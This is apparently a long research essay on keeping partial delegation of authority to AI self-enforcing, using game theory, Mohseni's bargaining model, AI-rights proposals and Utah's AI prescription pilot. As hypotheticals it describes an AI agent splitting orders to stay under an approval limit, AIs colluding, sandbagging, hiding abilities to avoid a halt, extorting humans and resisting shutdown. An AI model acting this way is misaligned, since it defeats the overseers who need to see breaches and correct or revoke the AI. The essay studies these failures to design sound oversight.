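# Mechanisms for making partial delegation to AI self-enforcing

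## What makes a partial delegation to AI enforce itself

In a partial delegation to AI, AI systems hold some real authority and humans keep the rest, including the right to take back what they delegated. Such arrangements are already common. Suppose a manufacturing firm lets an AI agent run its purchasing. The agent picks suppliers, negotiates prices and places orders of up to $50,000 on its own, but it has to ask a manager about larger ones. The firm can withdraw the agent's authority, which is called revocation, by ending its permissions or shutting it down.

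Researchers have begun to formalize the terms of such arrangements. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a mandate that records an agent's purpose, scope, authority and duration. Under this mandate, the agent can never pass on more authority than it holds. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes something like the spending limit, which it calls a "delegation envelope". The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. The envelope can tighten as the stakes rise, so that a $45,000 machine part needs clearer authorization than a box of gloves. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a spectrum of delegation that runs from treating an AI as a worst-case adversary to relying on it for everything with no means of stopping it. In between, people defer to AI on some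 tasks and keep others.

To protect its position, the firm can add a sunset clause, which ends the grant of authority on a set date unless the firm renews it. It can also set a tripwire, an observable condition (such as monthly spending 20% over forecast) chosen in advance that should trigger a pause, restriction or shutdown. A trusted monitor, an AI system that people judge safe enough, often because it is weaker, to watch a more capable one they do not trust, could read every order. If the firm sets several AI systems to check one another, they might collude, or cooperate against the people who set them to the task. An agent might also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability on a test, perhaps so that the firm would think it harmless.

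The firm's leverage is whatever it can withhold from the agent or impose on it to hold it to the terms. The capability gap is how far an AI system's abilities exceed those of the people or systems overseeing it. The firm can easily enforce a spending limit while the gap is small. It is less obvious why the limit would hold once the agent negotiates better than the managers and knows the firm's software better than they do.

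### Agreements without an enforcer

An arrangement is self-enforcing when each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, without an outside enforcer. The economist Lester Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, gave the basic rule: a party walks away only when the immediate gain from doing so is larger than everything it expects to gain, discounted to today, by carrying on. Write g for the one-time gain from cheating, b for the yearly gain from continuing, and δ (a number between 0 and 1) for the weight the party puts on next year's money relative to this year's. If cheating ends the relationship, the agreement holds as long as

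g ≤ δb / (1 − δ).

Suppose a supplier earns $10,000 a year from an account and could gain $50,000 by shipping one bad batch. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the future business is worth $90,000, so the supplier stays honest. If δ is 0.8, the future business is worth only $40,000, and the supplier ships the bad batch.

Telser (1987) returned to the theory in a book chapter of the same title, stressing that the injured party cannot turn to a judge and can only end the agreement after discovering the violation. Self-enforcement therefore relies on the injured party being able to discover violations and on the violator having future benefits to lose. Stump, Joshi and Kim (2001), in *A Model of Self-Enforcing Agreement Use in Business-to-Business Exchange Relationships*, applied the theory to corporate purchasing. They hypothesized, but did not test, that firms would rely on self-enforcement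 more where contracts are open-ended and buyers monitor results closely.

Ending the relationship is a poor threat when one side cannot leave. Political scientists have studied this problem in rulers, who control the courts that would have to enforce promises against them. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argued that limits on officials last only if respecting them is in the officials' interest, and that this depends on whether citizens can coordinate. In his game, two social groups agree to rebel together if the ruler violates the rights of either one. A group that expects no help from the other will probably not rebel, and a ruler who knows this can ignore the limits.

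To coordinate, people need something they can all see. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), James Fearon modeled citizens who observe only how the ruler treats them personally and cannot see small protests. In every equilibrium, the citizens get nothing. Regular elections change this result, partly because a cancelled election is a breach that everyone notices at once.

King John accepted Magna Carta in 1215 and disregarded its limits within 90 days, but the version reissued in 1225 lasted. Leeson and Suarez (2016), in *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, attribute the difference to three requirements that only the reissue met: clear public limits, benefits for both ruler and citizens, and benefits for every group whose help a rebellion would need. This is one case, and they do not claim to explain it fully. Mutual benefit matters because citizens strong enough to coerce a ruler can extract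 a promise so restrictive that he is better off breaking it and risking his throne. He may agree anyway, to buy time. Terms that leave an AI system with almost nothing to gain from compliance would have the same defect.

At first, the purchasing firm is closer to a party in one of Telser's agreements than to King John's barons, because it can drop its AI agent much as it would drop a supplier. But if every competitor also buys through AI, a firm that revokes its delegation alone bears all the resulting losses, and its position begins to resemble that of the group deciding whether to rebel first.

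### The commitment problem

So far the parties' relative strength has stayed fixed. When it shifts, a commitment problem arises because a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. The standard treatment is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why states fight when fighting is costly and some peaceful split would leave both better off.

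In his model two states divide a stake in every period. State A's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and will rise to p₂ in the next period, where it stays. Once stronger, A will demand a share that leaves its rival, B, just willing to accept. B can see this coming. If c is B's cost of war and δ the discount factor, B attacks in the first period whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In an illustrative example, the stake is worth 1 per period, p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and c = 1. Fighting now is worth 6 to B. Waiting is worth at most 1.9, because even if A concedes the entire stake today, it will take nine tenths of it in every later period. Both would do better with a permanent split of 35% for A and 65% for B than with war. B would get 6.5, and A would get 3.5 against at most 3 from fighting. But A cannot commit to keeping that split once it is stronger, so B fights.

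Fearon's states don't lie, and they understand each other's motives perfectly. Their distrust comes entirely from the situation. If B stands for humans and A for an increasingly capable AI system, better knowledge of the AI's present goals would not be enough to remove the problem. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out that an agent can keep learning after people have transferred authority to it, so the AI may not even stay the same party. Both sides can lose as a result, because humans who foresee the shift have reason to revoke the delegation early, or never to delegate, and so give up an arrangement that would have been worth having.

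B also has a commitment problem, which gets less attention. If B could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than give in, its bargaining power would not collapse and it would not need to attack in the first period. For humans who delegate to AI, the equivalent is a credible promise to revoke the delegation later, when revoking it would cause large losses.

Fearon also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and a war followed that both sides would rather have avoided. Authority over a firm's accounts and supplier relationships is somewhat similar, since an AI that holds it could use it to gain more. In Fearon's formal model, this kind of war occurs only if even the smallest possible transfer shifts the odds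 of winning by a large jump, which is a reason to hand over authority in small pieces. Doing so helps less if the AI's capability is also rising for other reasons, such as the vendor releasing a new model.

Repetition, which keeps the supplier honest, does not always help either. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most prefer to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live side by side, a threat to retaliate later is useless because the victim would be dead. Powell (2006) later showed that the commitment problems Fearon described, including preemptive and preventive war, share the same basic mechanism.

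### Two conditions for a delegation that lasts

For a partial delegation to enforce itself, the AI must do no better by resisting than by complying (the compliance condition), and humans must find it worthwhile to revoke the delegation when the AI breaks the terms (the revocation condition).

The compliance condition is

C ≥ qW + (1 − q)L.

C is the AI's payoff from complying, which includes standing down when humans revoke the delegation. Resistance succeeds with probability q and is then worth W to the AI; otherwise it is worth L. These payoffs need not involve feelings or self-interest. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), which brings the commitment problem into a formal model of human bargaining power over AI, treats a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does. For example, a purchasing agent trained to keep the warehouse full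 might avoid an approval step simply because approvals slow deliveries.

The revocation condition is

H > K.

H is the harm humans expect if they leave the AI in place after a breach. K is what humans lose by revoking the delegation, including the use of the AI.

Suppose the purchasing firm's agent has fixed abilities and values a fully stocked warehouse at 100. It values standing down at 40, because the orders it has already placed will still arrive. It could resist by ordering through an account the firm has forgotten about, with a 5% chance of success. Success is worth 100 and failure 0, so resistance is worth 5 and the compliance condition holds. It would continue to hold until the chance of success passed 40%.

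Suppose the agent then starts splitting large orders into pieces of under $50,000, so that no manager sees them, and the unneeded stock costs the firm $300,000 a year (H). The firm finds out, but it let its human buyers go long ago, and running purchasing without the agent would cost $900,000 a year (K) in salaries, worse prices and late deliveries. Because H is less than K, the firm complains to the vendor but leaves the agent running.

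This agent would have stood down if told to, but nobody tells it to, so the written limit of $50,000 an order has little force. The agent can waste up to $900,000 a year before the firm has a reason to act. Making the agent more obedient to shutdown commands wouldn't change this, but a cheaper alternative would. If the firm spent $100,000 a year keeping another vendor's agent ready, and switching to it would cost a further $200,000 a year, then H would exceed K and the threat to revoke would be believable. The firm has to arrange this before it needs it, and K tends to rise with each renewal as the firm relies more on the agent.

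A federation has a comparable double requirement, and meeting only half of it is not enough. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) observed in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* that something must stop the national government from overwhelming its member units and stop the units from undermining the federation, so the rules have to suit officials at every level.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

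In its draft *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes two kinds of delegation that go further than the purchasing agent's. In a trust handoff, the AI could now defeat you if it chose to, and you trust it not to. In a decision handoff, the AI makes the decisions in practice, whatever the formal arrangements are.

People can hand over trust and decisions to an AI on a small scale. A programmer hands over some trust by letting an AI write most of a codebase, knowing that it could hide security holes nobody would find, and hands over decisions by accepting nearly every suggestion with a keystroke. The scenario has larger examples. By September 2027, a system called Agent-4 helps run its own network security and is designing its successor, so its makers are doomed if it is disloyal. By July 2028, in a different branch, a system called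 Safer-4 obeys a human committee that has learned that objecting isn't worth the trouble. The draft compares this with a child king whose word is law, but whose vizier is the person to study to find out whether the kingdom will go to war.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI decision support: a system that draws up the list of options can acquire real authority while managers still give final approval.

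The draft treats decision handoff as more intense than trust handoff and predicts that it will come later, possibly much later. It also predicts that the people running AI programs will mostly hand over trust too early and decisions too late. The scenario illustrates that prediction but is not evidence for it.

A commenter, Onni, objected that it is hard to tell when trust has been handed over. A company's employees could destroy the company if they all decided to, but it seems odd to say that the shareholders have handed over trust, because the employees have nearly every incentive not to destroy it. The draft counts a system of diverse AIs checking one another as an extreme form of trust handoff, but elsewhere mentions such a system as a way of never handing over trust. Onni would rather ask how much oversight remains and how far power is concentrated in one AI. The reply expressed some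 dissatisfaction with the terms and agreed that they should be easier to measure, but denied that they were unfalsifiable.

The objection seems right that probably no one will be able to date the handoff of trust, and the draft describes both handoffs as matters of degree. The distinction between them is still useful when applied to the two conditions. Trust handoff corresponds to q rising toward 1, at which point compliance depends on what the AI prefers and hardly at all on what humans can do to it. The employees are different because any one of them acting alone would probably fail and lose a salary. Decision handoff mostly threatens the revocation condition, because people who no longer form their own view of a decision are unlikely to notice a breach or to believe they could manage without the AI.

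### Four questions for any design

The two conditions are hard to measure directly, but four simpler questions help assess them. These questions apply to a spending limit as well as to a national law.

- Can humans see a breach? The split orders were invisible to managers who looked only at orders above the limit. Where several people or institutions must respond together, each also needs to know that the others have seen it.
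- Can they still act on it? This covers both technical means and cost. A firm with a working off switch and no other way to buy steel has only part of what it needs.
- Does the AI gain by resisting? The answer depends on its chance of success, which grows with the capability gap, and on how much the terms leave it when it complies.
- Who enforces? Somebody in particular must have both the reason and the power to respond. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that when punishment is left to many separate people, they need both an incentive to punish and a shared standard for what deserves it.

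The proposed mechanisms differ in what they rely on for enforcement. Bargaining power protects humans for as long as the AI needs what they supply or they can impose losses on it. Grants of authority that expire require humans to decide periodically whether to renew them, while revocable grants let humans withdraw authority at any time. A company can set tripwires for itself, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did when it committed to pause at capability thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill on shutting down AI systems, relies on the state for enforcement. The off-switch game, a model of a machine that can allow or prevent its own shutdown, helps identify when an AI would have reason to allow it. A trusted monitor can help overseers watch a stronger system that they could not follow unaided. Independent AI systems can also check one another, provided they do not collude.

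## A bargaining model of human leverage over AI

One reason a partial delegation might last is that humans and AI may go on needing each other. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. The economist Robin Hanson relies on law instead, arguing that humans can live on income from what they own if all parties accept the same laws. Mohseni groups such hopes under mutualism, biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, and asks how long it would last with an AI that did not care about humans.

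Humans could be right to accept a peaceful deal with an AI and still end up worse off than if nobody had built it. They would refuse a deal that didn't beat their payoff if bargaining fails, which is how well off they would be if they and the AI stopped cooperating now. But the deal doesn't have to beat the pre-AI baseline, which is how well off they were before AI existed. The payoff if bargaining fails can be far below that baseline, because by then the AI might fight humans for land and energy, or simply outbid them.

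### Setting up the bargain

In the model, humans and the AI split one unit of resources.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| x | The share of resources that humans get, from 0 to 1 |
| s | How productive resources are in human hands (1 before AI) |
| x̄ | The support threshold: the smallest share that keeps human labor and institutions running |
| θ | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human support |
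| κ | The AI's capability: how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources |
| α | The AI's alignment: the weight it puts on the human payoff, from 0 to 1 |
| γ | The loss humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
| d | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |

The human payoff from share x is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx).

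Before AI, humans held all the resources (x = 1) at productivity s = 1, so the baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands (s = 5), humans reach 0.63 with a fifth of the resources, so their break-even share, x_h, is 0.2.

The AI produces κ(1 − x) if humans get at least the support threshold, and only θ times that if they get less. Its payoff is

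(1 − α) × output + α × u(x).

An AI with α = 0 gives humans resources only in exchange for what they provide. Because α depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs, its exact value matters less than whether it rises or falls.

### What the AI will pay for

Start with an AI that doesn't care about humans (α = 0) and that humans cannot hurt (γ = 0). If it keeps everything and does without them, it produces θκ. If it gives them a share x that keeps them working, it produces (1 − x)κ. It gains from the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ, and humans beat their baseline only if x is more than x_h. A share that satisfies both sides exists only if

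θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

This is the first part of Mohseni's Proposition 1. In the example, exchange alone can keep humans above their baseline only while θ is below 0.8, provided the support threshold is no higher than 0.2. Humans need 0.2 of the resources. An AI with θ = 0.7 would give up as much as 0.3, but one with θ = 0.9 would give up at most 0.1.

Capability, κ, does not appear in the condition because it multiplies both what the AI makes with humans and what it makes without them. An AI a thousand times more capable than today's would have just as much reason to pay humans if it still depended on them to the same degree. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking both what AI systems can do and how much of the labor, chips and power they use still requires people.

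The condition also limits how much comparative advantage can help humans. Smith argues that an AI with better things to do will leave some work to people, even if it could do that work better itself. In the model, this means that θ is below 1, but that alone isn't enough for humans. If their help adds 5% to the AI's maximum output, the AI will give up at most 5% of the resources for it, and in the example humans need 20%. Smith allows for a similar exception: if people can turn energy into computing, starving humans to make more AI could be worthwhile.

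A deal may not benefit humans even when it could. Under Proposition 2, as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, the human payoff falls to the higher of the payoff if bargaining fails and the payoff at the support threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and humans would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed (d = 0.5). They would get about 0.32 without a deal and 0.22 at the threshold, so a strong bargainer would leave them with about 0.32, half their pre-AI payoff. This is true even if the AI depends on them completely. Bargaining power here covers patience, speed and the ability to commit, and a capable AI might have a lot of all three.

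By Theorem 4, the agreed human share never rises, and the alignment humans require never falls, when the AI becomes more independent, when it gains bargaining power, or when humans have more to lose from a breakdown. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters to see how much bargaining power matters. A mutually beneficial share existed in 62% of them, but an AI with no alignment agreed to one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

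Human leverage also depends on whether suppliers compete. Suppose an AI needs data centers and any of ten similar countries could host them. The countries can undercut one another until the winner gets only what it would have had with no deal. Under Proposition 8, this happens however badly the AI needs the input. Even if the AI cannot do without humans as a group, no single supplier has leverage unless the suppliers act together or one of them controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere.

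A chokepoint of that kind, such as control over advanced chips, protects whoever holds it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about the elite at all, the elite stays above its baseline until θ reaches 0.92. Everyone else already needs an alignment of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. With the elite's values for both, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5 either.

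### When the AI needs nobody

Once θ reaches 1, humans have nothing left to withhold, but they may still be able to impose losses, which the second part of Proposition 1 adds to the bargain as γ. An uncaring AI will accept any human share below 1 − θ + γ, because it would lose γ by refusing, as well as whatever humans contribute. At full independence, γ alone has to exceed x_h, so in the example humans must be able to destroy or block more than 20% of what the AI could produce. This relationship is no longer mutualism, since the AI would do better if humans did not exist.

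Mohseni assumes that γ shrinks as capability grows. This is true if humans can do only a fixed amount of damage. Damage worth 3 units of output is 30% of what an AI with κ = 10 could produce, but only 3% at κ = 100. γ does not shrink if humans can instead deny the AI a fixed fraction of its resources. For example, people who could cut the power to 30% of all data centers would have γ = 0.3 at any level of capability, as long as the AI could not stop them or build its own supply. Whether leverage falls therefore depends on physical details that Mohseni takes as given, such as who can reach the power switches.

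The model also assumes that humans would go through with a breakdown that hurts them. The purchasing firm that could not afford to drop its agent is a reason to doubt this. Similarly, a threat to cut the AI's power is weaker if the cut would also cripple hospitals, because humans might not carry it out.

If humans have neither kind of leverage, only alignment can keep them above their baseline. Giving them the break-even share costs the AI κx_h in output, which it weighs at 1 − α, and raises the human payoff to the baseline b, which it weighs at α. Under the first part of Proposition 3, the AI does better with such a deal than without humans only if

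α > κx_h / (κx_h + b).

In the example, this lower bound is about 0.76 for κ = 10 and 0.97 for κ = 100. It applies however the parties bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the second part of the proposition gives exact requirements, which are higher, at about 0.84 and 0.98. As κ grows, the lower bound and the exact requirement both approach 1, which is perfect alignment.

That last step needs what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals: as the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what that unit is worth to humans at their break-even share. The premise could be false if human productivity keeps pace with the AI's. For example, if s rises from 5 to 50 while κ rises from 10 to 100, humans need only 2% of the resources, and the lower bound stays at 0.76. The premise could also be false if the AI wants something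 limited. When Mohseni reran the parameter combinations with a goal whose value did not grow with capability, none of them required an alignment of 0.9 or more. Where the AI's independence, its bargaining power and humans' losses from a breakdown were all high, the median requirement was 0.51, compared with 0.98 under insatiable goals. The case for near-perfect alignment therefore depends on the premise. Some alignment would still be needed without it, because an independent AI that does not care about humans and has nothing to fear from them still loses a little by leaving them anything.

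### Committing while humans can still halt

Proposition 5 extends the model over time. In the first period, humans and the AI reach an agreement. Humans can then halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI and keep the terms they have. If they let the transition go ahead, the two sides bargain again with their new strengths.

Suppose the AI starts with κ = 2 and the agreement gives humans 35% of the resources. Humans then get a payoff of about 0.83 and the AI gets 1.3. If the transition goes ahead, the AI will have κ = 100, full independence, no care for humans and nothing to fear from them. No split will then be acceptable to both sides, and humans will be left with 0.32 while the AI gets 100. Humans who foresee this will halt. If the AI could bind itself in advance to leave humans 40% of the resources, humans would get about 0.86 and the AI 60, so both would do better than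 if humans halted. This is Fearon's commitment problem, with a halt in place of war.

The example also shows why the timing of a commitment device matters. While humans can still halt, the AI's alternative to a deal is worth 1.3, so it would gain even from a deal that left humans nearly 99% of the resources. After the transition, its alternative is worth 100, so no deal would benefit it. Humans will therefore get better terms if they negotiate the commitment while they can still halt. They must be willing to halt and know when to do so, and knowing when is difficult if a capable AI can avoid a halt by hiding its abilities.

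Partial alignment can make the transition harder. In Mohseni's numerical example, humans halt inefficiently in 65% of the possible later states if the AI has no alignment, and in 86% if its alignment, α, is 0.8. The better-aligned AI gives humans such a good deal in the first period that they have more to lose by continuing. The problem disappears only when α passes about 0.995.

Getting the AI to agree to 40% is easier than holding it to that. Once it is independent, it could take everything and raise its output from 60 to 100, so deterring a breach takes a penalty of at least 40. If humans can still impose a penalty that large, they have kept their leverage, and the device mainly records what they will use it for. If they cannot, something else has to enforce the agreement against an AI that may be able to outthink it. Mohseni sees two possible enforcers. One is another AI, which will protect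 humans only if it cares enough about them. If it comes from the same population as the AIs it polices, it may also become less reliable as misaligned systems spread. The other is a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Either option moves the alignment question to the enforcer without answering it.

Moving the question could still be worthwhile, because an enforcer with one narrow job might be easier to build and check than an AI that runs an economy. This suggests using the time before the transition to build the enforcer as well as to negotiate. Proposition 5 also treats the AI as one party with the same alignment in both periods. In practice, the AI in the second period may be a new model that never made the commitment, so a commitment that depends on one system's behavior would be less useful than one built into the hardware or institutions that its successors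 will rely on.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are more hopeful about exchange. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) starts from a world in which AI systems have no legal standing and their owners may delete them at will. Humans and a misaligned AI can each attack or ignore the other. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects humans to shut it down.

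Salib and Goldstein find that a legal right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. Such a right transfers value from humans to the AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Both can be satisfied when there is 5,000 to divide, but not if an attacker gains only 3,999. The AI would also doubt that humans will keep a promise that takes value from them for long.

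The article's preferred remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A treaty between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have had by attacking. The article cites two studies as evidence that commerce restrains violence. One found lower religious conflict in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. The other, a randomized trial, found that Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

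The arithmetic leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein expect that discounting would generally only raise the number of trades required, but with these payoffs that is true only if the parties are patient. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Parties that trade every day would meet this condition with an annual discount factor of about 0.8, but parties that trade once a year almost certainly would not. Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so each side has to trust the other to choose trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that coordination matters and argue that legal rights would help by signaling which choice humans intend to make.

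A harder problem in Mohseni's model is that the 3 units per trade are not guaranteed to last. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with humans becomes more valuable to an AI as it grows more capable, because its own time is worth more. The total gain may well grow, but what the AI will give up to keep trading is limited by the fraction of its output that depends on humans. Once that fraction reaches zero, contract rights give it no reason to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein say much the same about what they call high-power AI, which could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and would gain nothing from them. Granting or withholding rights then makes no difference, they write: "We are dead either way." They intend their proposal for AIs of moderate power, a range they expect to be wide.

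Even within that range, trade may not keep the peace if both sides can foresee when it will end. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their game depends on the game having no fixed last round. They also argue that contract rights avoid the logic of preventive war, because trade creates value instead of transferring it. But Fearon's two states would also both gain from peace, and the declining one attacks because it does not expect to receive its share later. Goldstein's own *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026) is less reassuring. In Mohseni's summary, it argues that commitment problems and information failures are unusually likely between humans and AI.

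Some of the article's other suggestions are ways to keep γ high. Courts could stop recognizing an AI's property if it used its wealth to become more dangerous, which would be a serious loss for an AI that still earns its income under human law. Humans could also prepare a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources the AI values if it took over. In the s = 5 example, such a system would have to threaten more than a fifth of an independent AI's potential output, and the AI would have to believe the system would work. The AI would have reason to put up with these threats only until it found a way around them.

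Even a lasting peace would not settle Mohseni's question, because the humans left with half of their pre-AI payoff are also at peace. Salib and Goldstein compare trade with war, and almost any deal looks good compared with war.

### An AI that has no reason to attack

Independence might make an AI less dangerous in one respect. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) supports legal rights for AI systems on grounds similar to Salib and Goldstein's, because an AI that can pursue its goals openly has less need to deceive anyone. When the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the balance of power would shift, Barnett replied that harming humans would become easier over time but also less important. Hunter-gatherers almost never stand in the way of a modern city dweller's plans, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have reason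 to oppose them.

Barnett recognizes that wild animals may be the better comparison, since people destroy their habitats without ill will. He gives three reasons to expect humans to fare better. Humans can negotiate and make agreements. AIs may adopt norms that protect weaker agents, because each of them may one day be weaker than its successors. And humans may be able to enhance themselves enough to keep up.

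Byrnes mainly worried about extortion. AIs that could profitably wipe humans out might offer to refrain in exchange for payment, then demand more. As war became less risky for the AIs, their demands would grow until humans had nothing left to give. Barnett answered that AI would add so much to the economy that humans would probably still be better off under extortion than if AI had never existed, and that humans could at least expect a comfortable retirement.

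Mohseni's model tests this last claim most directly, and a larger total is not enough to establish it. With s = 5, AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, yet humans who get less than a fifth of them are worse off than before. Mohseni accepts that Barnett's claim holds if d = 0, meaning that humans keep everything they had when cooperation ends. The disagreement is then about whether an AI with no hostile intentions would still compete for the same land, energy and materials. It would if its goals were insatiable, but it might not if they were modest, in which case Barnett's retirement would take few resources to provide.

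For a partial delegation, a comfortable retirement is not the whole of what humans want to keep, because they also want to be able to take authority back. Mohseni extends the model to humans who value control, with weight c, and who use it to correct the AI with probability ρ. If no gain in consumption could make up for losing all control, then humans facing an AI with full bargaining power stay above their baseline only if

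α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c),

where g, which is at most 1, is the value the AI places on its own goal at the agreed share. Take g = 1 and c = 0.3. If humans would use their control to correct the AI 30% of the time, α must be at least 0.5. If they would do so 90% of the time, it must be at least 0.75. More effective oversight gives the AI more reason to avoid it. This requirement doesn't grow with capability and doesn't depend on insatiable goals, so it is probably the more relevant one for an AI with modest aims that would happily feed everyone but would rather not be switched off.

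### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

A narrower use of bargaining is to make deals with particular AI systems while they are weak. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AIs that are plotting against their developers but have little chance of taking over. Humans could reward them for revealing their misalignment and helping guard against more dangerous successors. These AIs may have no better option than a modest reward, whereas one that could take over might want a substantial fraction of control over the future.

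Under the compliance condition, the promise needed to prevent resistance grows quickly with the AI's chance of success. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one is worth nothing, and the AI thinks there is a 25% chance that humans will keep their promise. With a 5% chance of success, resistance is worth 5, and the AI will accept a promise of 20. With a 60% chance, the promise has to be worth 240, which is more than a successful takeover.

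Raising that 25% would let humans offer less in every deal, but it is hard to do. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans have a great deal of control over what an AI sees and remembers, so it cannot easily check what they tell it. The humans' promise is in doubt because the AI does its part first and may be obsolete by the time compensation is due. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) describes deals in which AI systems agree to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans compensate them later, after verifying that they complied. Such a deal can enforce itself only if someone still has a reason to compensate an AI that can no longer do anything for them.

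*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so that little depends on long-term promises. Such deals resemble Salib and Goldstein's small contracts. They also suit a weaker AI that is selling information about its own misalignment, since that information is most useful right away.

It is also unclear who the other party to the deal would be. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the questions of whether models can want payment at all, and whether a deal would be with a single conversation or something longer-lived. Mohseni's approach avoids the first question because it requires only that payment reliably change what the AI does. It doesn't resolve the second, since a payment promised to one conversation may not influence the next.

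A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that the case for offering deals is extremely strong if some misaligned AIs value additional resources less and less at the largest scales, because a tiny fraction of the future's resources would then be enough to secure their cooperation. An AI with insatiable goals might accept the same offer while it was weak, but it would demand more as its chances of winning rose.

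## Grants of authority that expire or can be revoked

Threats and payments protect humans only while someone maintains them. A sunset clause takes less effort because the AI's authority ends if nobody does anything. People who have noticed a problem only have to withhold their consent, since those who want the AI to continue have to make the case for it. But the clause protects humans only if they make the renewal decision well, and those who depend on the AI may renew its authority regardless of what they have learned about it.

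### An AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

In October 2025 Utah agreed to let an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions, a job that state law reserves for licensed practitioners. The state left the law unchanged, but its licensing division promised not to enforce it against Doctronic for 12 months, provided that the company followed the terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI may add 30, 60 or 90 days to a prescription that a clinician has already written, but it may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

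A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

The agreement loosens supervision in stages. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients after it does. After that, they review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since made the first stage harder to pass. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance, and the Office still has to approve the move.

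Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If the company fails to meet an obligation, the Office can demand a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. Otherwise the grant expires after 12 months. Doctronic can request an extension of up to a year, and the Office has to decide before the first term ends. The agreement allows one extension, while the state's FAQ allows up to two. If nobody acts, the AI loses its authority and the old rule applies again.

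The state's threat to end the pilot is credible in the first stage. Doctors still approve every renewal, so patients and clinics would lose little if the pilot ended, and K in the revocation condition is close to zero.

A dispute in April 2026 showed that the state, rather than its medical licensing board, would make that decision. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and it argued that every refill requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. The state declined the next day because a doctor was still approving each renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It added that the Office could cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks.

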